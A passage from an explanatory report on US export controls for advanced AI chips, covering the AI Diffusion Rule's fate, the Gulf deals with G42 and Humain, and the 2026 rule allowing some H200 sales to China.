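He also said that the rule was already harming American interests and would weaken the country's competitiveness. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" without stifling innovation, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. Neither estimated lost sales in these statements.

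Oracle, which runs cloud data centers in many countries, began campaigning against the rule while it was still a draft. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, predicted that the United States would cede most advanced AI deployments to China, and in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) he called the proposal the worst government technology idea in history. In a longer piece on January 5, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), he argued that AI chips had become ordinary parts of commercial clouds, where banks use them to detect fraud and hospitals use them to improve care. He claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent.

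That figure does not seem to fit the final rule. Even if the middle group had accounted for a very large share of demand, its buyers could have bought American chips under the small-order exception, the country allocation and the validated end user program. Glueck also dismissed the small-order exception as almost meaningless and described its caps as country-specific. The final rule instead capped each buyer at 1,700 H100s a year, so a country with a hundred eligible buyers could have imported 170,000 a year. Still, 1,700 chips a year was very little for a single cloud company serving a whole region, so Glueck's complaint was reasonable in that case.

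Glueck's best argument was that a data center large enough to train a leading model draws too much electricity to hide, so the government should identify those few sites, find out who controls them and who their customers are, and leave the rest of the industry alone. BIS's evidence that Chinese subsidiaries were buying chips abroad partly answers this, since small purchases can add up without any one buyer attracting attention. A data center that is easy to find can also have customers that outsiders cannot identify. Glueck's proposal accounted for this by including customers, but someone would have had to collect that information, and in most of the world BIS could demand it only as a condition of supplying chips.

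Glueck also objected to the security standards. He argued that commercial data centers, including most of those in the United States, did not meet FedRAMP High and had no reason to, because it was meant for sensitive government data. BIS set the standards because it feared that malicious actors would steal the weights of leading models. That reasoning fits a site that stores such weights but fits poorly with a data center that runs a bank's fraud detection. BIS applied the same standards to both if their owners wanted validated status.

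Microsoft disagreed with Oracle about the standards but also disliked the limits. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft asked the new administration to keep the security requirements and the restrictions on use, remove the caps on quantity, and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier. It said that customers in that tier had begun to doubt whether they could buy enough computing capacity in future, and that they would turn to China, as many countries had for 5G networks.

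Under BIS's design, the caps stopped buyers from refusing the validated end user program and ordering as many chips as they liked under ordinary licenses. Microsoft also wanted chips to go only to data centers that met the standards, but BIS could have ensured that by putting the standards in every large license. The caps were necessary only for BIS's other aim, keeping the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. The dispute therefore comes down to how dangerous a well-guarded cluster in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi is compared with the same cluster in Texas. BIS thought it was more dangerous, because even a trusted foreign site adds some risk of theft or diversion. Microsoft thought the extra risk was smaller than the harm of driving customers away.

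Microsoft had a commercial interest in the AI Diffusion Rule. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it in the United States, so the requirement to keep half its computing power there would probably not have constrained it. The 7 percent limit might have constrained it in countries where it was expanding.

### Europe and the middle group

The European Commission also objected on the day of the release. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that the EU should be able to buy advanced chips without limits and that it was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split the single market, in which companies are supposed to operate on equal terms across all member states.

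Because of the headquarters condition, companies operating in the same allied country would have faced different rules. If a German company and a Polish company each ran a data center in Frankfurt, the German company could have used its certificate to buy 10,000 H100s, while the Polish company would have needed a license. The exception would not have covered a second site the German company built in Warsaw, because it applied only to chips that stayed in the allied group.

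Poland's government could double the national allocation by offering assurances, and Polish companies could apply for national status, but these options did not explain why Poland was in the middle group. BIS's two criteria, measures against diversion and a suitable business environment, do not obviously separate Spain from Portugal or Belgium from Luxembourg. Glueck pointed out that neither of the American threat assessments BIS cited had named Portugal as a concern. According to Microsoft, Polish leaders were questioning their own country's placement in February 2025, when the company announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers there.

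### In force but not enforced

When the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, it called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", but its announcement left the rule's legal status unclear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that one version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission and another said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete.

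The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A company that shipped 3,000 H100s to a Polish buyer in that period without a license was technically breaking the law, but BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the rule. Commerce argued that this promise only stated how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed in its decision of May 12, 2026. It found that a blanket policy of not enforcing a regulation, with no further step planned for the policy, was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, which can vote to overturn new rules. The decision did not revive the licensing scheme. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier (2026), a Washington law firm, still described the rule as unenforced but not formally rescinded.

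BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its rule on remote access. It removed the control on model weights and several license exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the exception for manufacturing. In the 2025 rule, this exception let private companies outside the D:5 countries receive controlled chips without a license to build them into servers or store them, provided that the finished products were not bound for China or another D:5 country. Companies could not use the exception to train models.

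### The draft of early 2026

In 2025, Commerce had promised a simpler replacement. Its spring regulatory agenda that year, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), mentioned "a more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology. On February 26, 2026, Commerce submitted a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations before agencies issue them.

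The public knows the draft's contents mainly through journalists. Alper and Nellis of Reuters, who saw a document describing the plan, reported on March 5 that the licensing requirement could reach even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips. For an exemption, the seller would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevented them from being linked into a larger cluster. For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances, as Saudi Arabia already had. For up to 200,000, American export officials might also visit the site.

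Accounts of the top tier differ. Alper and Nellis wrote that Commerce was considering requiring investment in American AI data centers or security guarantees for 200,000 chips or more. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* described both investment and security talks between the two governments. It also mentioned a dollar-for-dollar formula, under which a buyer's country invests one dollar in American AI for every dollar it spends on its own. Recent licenses for the United Arab Emirates included that term, but the draft might not have applied it everywhere. The article's warning that matching investment would double the price of chips is too strong, because a country that invests in an American data center owns part of it afterward. Its real cost is the difference between this investment and the one it would have preferred.

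Tom's Hardware gave the thresholds in GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 60,000, or nearly four H100s. On that basis, the two schemes compare as follows:

| | Rule of January 2025 | Draft of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allied countries | Mostly exempt | License needed, as elsewhere |
| Small orders | No license up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year | Simplified treatment up to 1,000 GB300s (about 3,800 H100s), with monitoring and a block on clustering |
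| Larger orders | Licenses until the country had about 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with government assurances | Government assurances up to 100,000 chips; possible site visits up to 200,000 |
| Largest orders | Up to about 320,000 H100s per approved company per country in 2027 | From 200,000 GB300s (about 760,000 H100s): investment in American AI, security guarantees, or both |
| Model weights | License needed for the largest closed models | Not covered |

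The draft was much stricter than the Biden rule for allies such as Germany and Japan, which would have lost their exemption, but it could have been more generous to countries such as India and Poland. Neither report describes a maximum number of chips, and the top tier began at more than twice the computing power that a national validated end user could have had in 2027 under the Biden rule. Officials would have negotiated each large request, whereas BIS had published the quantities in advance in 2025.

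The United States also changed what it asked for in return. In 2025 BIS had offered more chips in exchange for better security at the foreign site. The 2026 draft sought investment in American data centers, which does nothing to protect chips abroad. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, who had been a national security official under Biden, told Alper and Nellis that the rule could help prevent diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought its worldwide scope was too broad, and raised the concern that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than it wanted security. The draft's site visits and limits on clustering suggest that security was at least part of the purpose.

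Commerce confirmed on March 5 that it was discussing new rules but denied that it would return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it wanted to formalize the approach it had used in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The denial was fair on the country caps and the model-weight control, but the draft went further than the Biden framework on the central point, the need for American permission. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have to seek permission for virtually all exports of AI chips.

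Eight days later, on March 13, Commerce withdrew the draft without giving a reason on the government's website. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, quoted a former official who thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine global dominance in AI with national security. People familiar with the text had also told Reuters that the draft itself seemed quite burdensome. A serving official said that the rule had only been a draft and the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Commerce still had the Gulf agreements it had hoped to turn into a general rule.

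## Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Under the 2023 chip rules, sellers needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia. Although the rules presumed that license applications would be approved, the largest orders waited for political agreements. American officials negotiated with one company or one government at a time and put the conditions into licenses and side agreements that are mostly secret. By late 2026, the main Emirati AI company could import chips without a license, while its Saudi counterpart still needed one.

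### Microsoft, G42 and Huawei

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that builds data centers and has subsidiaries in fields from spacecraft to genomics. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42's promise to divest from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, allowed Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, as Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. Around the same time, G42 told members of Congress that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

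In April 2024, Microsoft and G42 concluded an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Microsoft describes it as a binding framework between two private companies, developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The companies agreed to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer checks. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could presumably go to court or withdraw. The US government is not a party, so it would have to act through export licenses.

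Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration. The licenses allowed it to build up computing power there equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, using a mix of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s.

### The agreements of May 2025

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, the two governments announced plans for an AI campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would build the campus and several American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The computing would be reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google) and approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments promised to strengthen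 know-your-customer checks. The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank.

The *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a short agreement published by the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that the campus will meet "robust US security standards" but doesn't name any. The two governments also agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress and to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The UAE agreed, as a condition of access to the chips, to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure.

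Saudi Arabia reached its own agreement with the United States. Nvidia planned to supply an initial 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, the country's main AI company, which the Saudi government backs. Sellers still needed export licenses before shipping to Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Months after Trump's visit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not issued any, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*.

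### Licenses for American and local companies

Microsoft received the Trump administration's first licenses for the UAE in September 2025. They covered GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, and Smith said the company had to meet "very strict conditions". BIS also approved chips for Oracle's projects in the UAE. These approvals did not cover Emirati companies such as G42. Smith told Semafor that the security work behind the approvals would help other American cloud companies expand in the UAE.

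On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved sales to the local companies themselves, allowing G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times that number (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the quantities.

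| Approval | Company | Maximum stated | Approximate equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | Microsoft | 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |

The last column converts the figures using TPP, which is about 5,000 for an A100. On that basis, G42's approval was about seven times as large as the one Microsoft received two months earlier. It also exceeded the three-year allocation that all the UAE's ordinary license holders would have shared under the AI Diffusion Rule, even with government assurances. Commerce did not publish a formula for the amount.

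### License-free chips for the UAE

BIS went further in July 2026 with a final rule, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the UAE out of Group D:4 and into A:5. Normally that would have ended the license requirement for AI chips, apart from sales to companies with Chinese parents. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted the buyers on a new list:

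- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, its cloud company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers can receive. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which sit on the committee that reviewed data centers under the 2024 program, have no stated role. The rule also doesn't list any security standards that an applicant's data center must meet.

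The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two firms have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. BIS does not define that term. The definition matters because reincorporating G42 in Delaware would leave the same people in control of the chips, while a sale to American owners could change who runs the data centers.

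BIS gave mainly military and diplomatic reasons for the change. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and said the country had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. The rule did not change Saudi Arabia's status, so Humain still needs licenses.

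### Capacity in late 2026

The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May 2025 that the campus would have 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). Construction roughly kept to that schedule. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data-center subsidiary, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts by early December 2026. Khazna was starting to test their power, cooling and other systems before regular use. The 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

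Humain's work with Nvidia was at an earlier stage. In October 2026, the two companies announced plans for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with the first phase starting by the end of the year and large deployments from mid-2027, as Hancock reports. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data center with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Humain's figures work out to about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 35,000 chips in G42's 2025 license would need about 110 megawatts, a little more than half the capacity of the two new buildings. The full campus could power about 1.6 million chips. These estimates are rough, and there seems to be no official count of how many of the approved chips have arrived in either country.

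### American operators and local owners

When Microsoft puts chips in its own data center in the UAE, it has to meet the license conditions itself. It hires the staff, controls the administrators' accounts and decides who may rent. Because its headquarters and most senior executives are in the United States, BIS can fine it or restrict its other exports, and American courts can order it to produce records. The Emirati government does not control the company, though it could still seize the building or pressure local employees.

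If G42 buys the chips, the exporter is usually Nvidia or a server maker. The exporter must check G42 before shipping and watch for red flags, but it does not see who rents the chips later, so G42 has to screen those customers. When Commerce approved G42's purchases in 2025, BIS did not treat renting as an export, so any duty to screen renters came from license conditions or private agreements.

Suppose a startup in Dubai with a hidden Chinese owner wants to rent 500 chips. If it approaches Microsoft, Microsoft has to identify the owner, and American investigators can question Microsoft in the United States. If it approaches G42, investigators depend on G42's records and Emirati cooperation. BIS could respond to a violation by stopping further deliveries or putting G42 on the Entity List. Both threats are serious because G42 needs hundreds of thousands more chips, but carrying them out would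 damage relations with the UAE, a military partner.

The Emirati government's assurances are supposed to make up for this weaker control. They are most useful if the government is independent of the company it supervises. G42's chairman is also the country's national security adviser, so the company's promises and the government's come partly from the same person.

Stargate UAE combines the two models. G42 is building the cluster for an American customer, OpenAI, and American companies are to help operate the campus. Commerce's description does not specify who will control the administrators' accounts or settle disagreements about customers. A Chinese laboratory cannot rent chips that OpenAI is using, but if OpenAI runs its models on the campus, it has to protect their weights in a building that an Emirati company built.

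### What the public knows about security

Most of what is public about G42's security comes from G42. It keeps American chips in a Regulated Technology Environment, which it says it developed under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments. The environment has physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and measures to keep the regulated systems separate. G42 says its controls follow the "principles" of NIST 800-53, the catalog behind FedRAMP High. That is a weaker commitment than the yearly outside assessment that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required. G42 does not say which level it follows or what would disqualify a job applicant.

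Al Otaiba promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments". BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities. These statements leave out who the auditors are, how often they visit, and whether American officials can arrive unannounced and read customer lists and usage logs.

In February 2026, G42 proposed a system that would let American authorities continuously verify where each chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorized. G42 would also use cryptography to track the computing work. The company presented this as an alternative to periodic audits, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). G42 said it intended to build the system, but after the June summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains that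 the UAE joined in January 2026, the UAE Embassy wrote that the system "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility". G42 may have started using it in the meantime, but neither the company nor the embassy backs the claim with test results.

Tracking each chip's location would help catch someone shipping chips out of the country, but not a Chinese customer using them remotely through a front company. To detect that customer, American officials would need usage records that identify the people behind each account and a way to confirm that G42 had not altered the records.

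Several important terms appear to be unpublished:

- the security conditions in Microsoft's, G42's and Humain's licenses
- the full text of the agreement between Microsoft and G42
- the assurances that Saudi Arabia had to give the US government, which Alper and Nellis reported
- the criteria for approving cloud providers on the Abu Dhabi campus
- the results of any audits or inspections

People familiar with the agreements told Hawkins that some of the terms are meant to stop sensitive technology from reaching foreign adversaries, but they declined to describe the conditions on the G42 and Humain approvals. Even less is public about Humain's security than about G42's, although Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

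The July 2026 rule also makes it less clear which conditions still apply. G42 does not need a license for chips it receives under the rule, so BIS cannot attach license conditions to them, and the rule contains no security or reporting requirements for G42's data centers. The general controls on end uses and end users still apply, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep checking for restricted parties and sanctions. Conditions in the 2025 license presumably still cover the chips G42 received under that license. For chips received under the 2026 rule, the United States seems to rely on its agreement with the UAE, any private commitments from G42, and the power to remove G42 from the list or let its approval expire.

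### The dispute over the Gulf agreements

Supporters of the exports include Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, who argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) that clear security standards give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. When Microsoft announced its licenses, he told The National, in *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025), that they marked a shift from "blanket restriction to managed diffusion". In his view, the United States gains more influence over how other countries build AI infrastructure by supplying it with conditions attached than by refusing to supply it.

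G42's promise to drop Huawei is good evidence for this view. Before most of the chips had arrived, this large company agreed to give up a Chinese supplier so it could work with an American one. But the promise was about equipment, and a data center with no Chinese equipment can still have Chinese customers.

Critics worry mainly about who will use the computing power. Hawkins reports that some national security officials in the Trump administration worried about the Gulf states' ties to Beijing and feared that the computers or AI systems could help China's military. After the July rule, critics warned that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing (Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, replied that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate"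 (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The promise to reserve the campus for American hyperscalers and approved providers addresses this concern more directly. If both governments enforce it, a Chinese company could not rent there directly, though it might still become a customer of an approved provider. But the promise covers only the campus, and G42 can receive chips at its other sites in the UAE under the July rule.

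Critics also object to placing so much strategic computing power outside American jurisdiction. The United States can stop new deliveries, but it cannot easily recover chips already installed in Abu Dhabi. Supporters can reply that control over deliveries provides lasting leverage, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and G42 will want replacements. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about gradual violations of the terms, but not to concerns about a sudden seizure in a crisis, when even older chips would be valuable.

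The secrecy of the terms is harder to defend. Governments have good reason to hide the location of guards or the design of a network, which attackers could use, but less reason to hide who audits a data center, whether it passed, or which kinds of customers it must refuse. BIS published a long list of security requirements in January 2025, so it evidently saw no danger in making general standards public.

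Without published criteria, outsiders also cannot tell why one company gets better treatment than another. In the July rule, BIS said that it intended to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, but gave no specific reason that Congress could test. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a stablecoin (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) from a company affiliated with the Trump family. This connection does not prove that the investment influenced BIS. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks.

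Lawmakers renewed their push for tighter chip controls in November 2026, after Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive unsettled the company. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted Congress to add them to the annual defense bill. Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals would probably survive Huang's exit because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also expected Nvidia to honor its contracts, probably with closer attention to compliance and end-use checks.

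## The 2026 rule allowing some chip sales to China

On January 15, 2026, BIS began reviewing some sales of advanced AI chips to China, the main target of its controls since 2022, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The chips had to be no more powerful than roughly Nvidia's H200, and the exporter had to meet a list of conditions. BIS approved sales of hundreds of thousands of chips within months, but the Chinese government let few of them into the mainland, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

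### Which chips qualify

A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the working memory beside the processor, and its bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between the two each second. Bandwidth matters most when a company runs a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text.

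The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800. Nvidia gave it more and faster memory. By the makers' published specifications, the main chips compare as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

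BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and it seems to have set the limits to include them, since the MI325X is less than 1 percent under the TPP ceiling. Nvidia's newer chips exceed the limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. Slowing a B200's arithmetic would not qualify it, because its memory would still be too fast.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will deny licenses for chips shipped to China from a third country and for chips going to a Chinese company's sites elsewhere. The Shanghai developer that rented H100s in Malaysia could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial. BIS did not explain why it treats these cases differently.

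### The conditions

The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, will not divert capacity from American buyers. BIS can check the first promise against the exporter's order book and delivery times. The promise about foundries is harder to check. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses closely related processes for the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips, so a production slot for one could arguably have gone to the other. The condition also leaves out memory, although both chips use the same type.

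A second limit concerns volume:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States

BIS counts each product separately, from its first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. A chip designed only for China would have a quota of zero. The H200's quota will stop growing once American customers stop buying it. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so to check the figures, BIS needs both the exporter's shipment records and a way to tell which servers stayed in the United States.

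Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' processing power, memory and connection speeds. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It only has to test a sample that it chooses from each batch. This condition is the easiest to verify, and it protects against someone shipping a stronger chip labeled as an H200.

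The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no company on the Entity List is involved. A company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies does not automatically fall into these categories. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to that list on June 8. BIS had already cleared chips for all three.

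The last conditions concern remote access. The Chinese buyer must describe its know-your-customer checks and its physical security, and the exporter passes the descriptions to BIS. The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. In January 2026, BIS had no comparable requirement for a Malaysian-owned data center with Chinese customers.

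A buyer that rents out the chips must not transfer weights trained on them to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. It also must not let a prohibited party use "any algorithm trained on" the chips. Read literally, these conditions would stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s, as it has done with many of its Qwen models, because anyone could download them. They would also require the operator of a public chatbot that runs on such a model to keep out military users, even though anyone can sign up. BIS didn't discuss either case in the rule.

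### The 25 percent payment

President Trump had announced the sales on social media, writing that 25 percent would "be paid to the United States of America", according to ArcaMax. BIS did not mention a payment in the rule. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the government instead charges a 25 percent tariff when eligible chips enter the United States on their way to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would not otherwise pass through American customs.

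The payment is probably structured as an import tariff because of two legal restrictions. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, forbids fees for license applications. An import tariff formally avoids both, though a court might ask whether a tariff on goods going straight to China is really an export tax. The payment does not make the chips more secure, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

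### Licenses and deliveries

The best figures on licenses come from normally confidential records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on November 19, 2026, using his powers under the 2018 law. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS granted these approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, including 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD (Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)).

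The 50 percent limit may explain part of the gap between requests and approvals. If all the chips had been H200s, approving every request would have required American shipments of almost 7 million chips, while approving the number BIS did would have required about 1.8 million. It is unclear from the records how closely BIS examined the applications. The committee said that Nvidia had asked to use intermediaries that might be fronts for chip smuggling. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

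Shipments were small at first. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

In early November, two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. At $30,000 a chip, that would be only 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as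 sold, or the estimate may be too high.

On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Her statement about shipments is stronger evidence of a halt than the forecast, which would mean little alone because Nvidia had also assumed no data-center chip sales to China in its August outlook and then made $2.4 billion in such sales.

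### China's response

The Chinese government created its own case-by-case system for licensing imports of the chips. Most of the chips that American licenses allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them, but it lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips kept there are already in China under American law.

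In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference. This was a sensible way to ration the H200s if the aim was to build up a domestic industry. Chinese developers would get American chips for the work in which Chinese chips were weakest, and Chinese chipmakers would keep a large market in which to improve.

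Chinese companies themselves wanted more chips. According to AsiaOne, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by late October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the American rules.

### Bills in Congress

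Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, before BIS published its rule. The bill would require Commerce to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and would give lawmakers 30 days to respond (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025)). It would also write the license requirement into law, so BIS could not remove it by changing its own regulations.

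The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21 (Roll Call, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post saying it would limit the president's options in dealing with China. The bill follows the model of arms sales, which Congress can review but has rarely stopped, since the president can veto a resolution against a sale. The bill's main practical effect might be to make large licenses public before the chips left. Under the current law, the public learned the totals six months after the approvals.

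The SAFE Chips Act, which senators introduced earlier that December, would require Commerce for 30 months to refuse licenses for any chips more powerful than those China could already buy. The Chip Security Act, which Mast's committee also advanced, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. None of these bills had become law by late November, when leaders in both parties were still trying to put chip controls into the annual defense bill.

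Democrats had also sought information through the 2018 law, which lets the senior minority member of a responsible committee demand licensing records. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren did so when the administration announced its plans, according to Meeks's office.

### Dependence or added capacity

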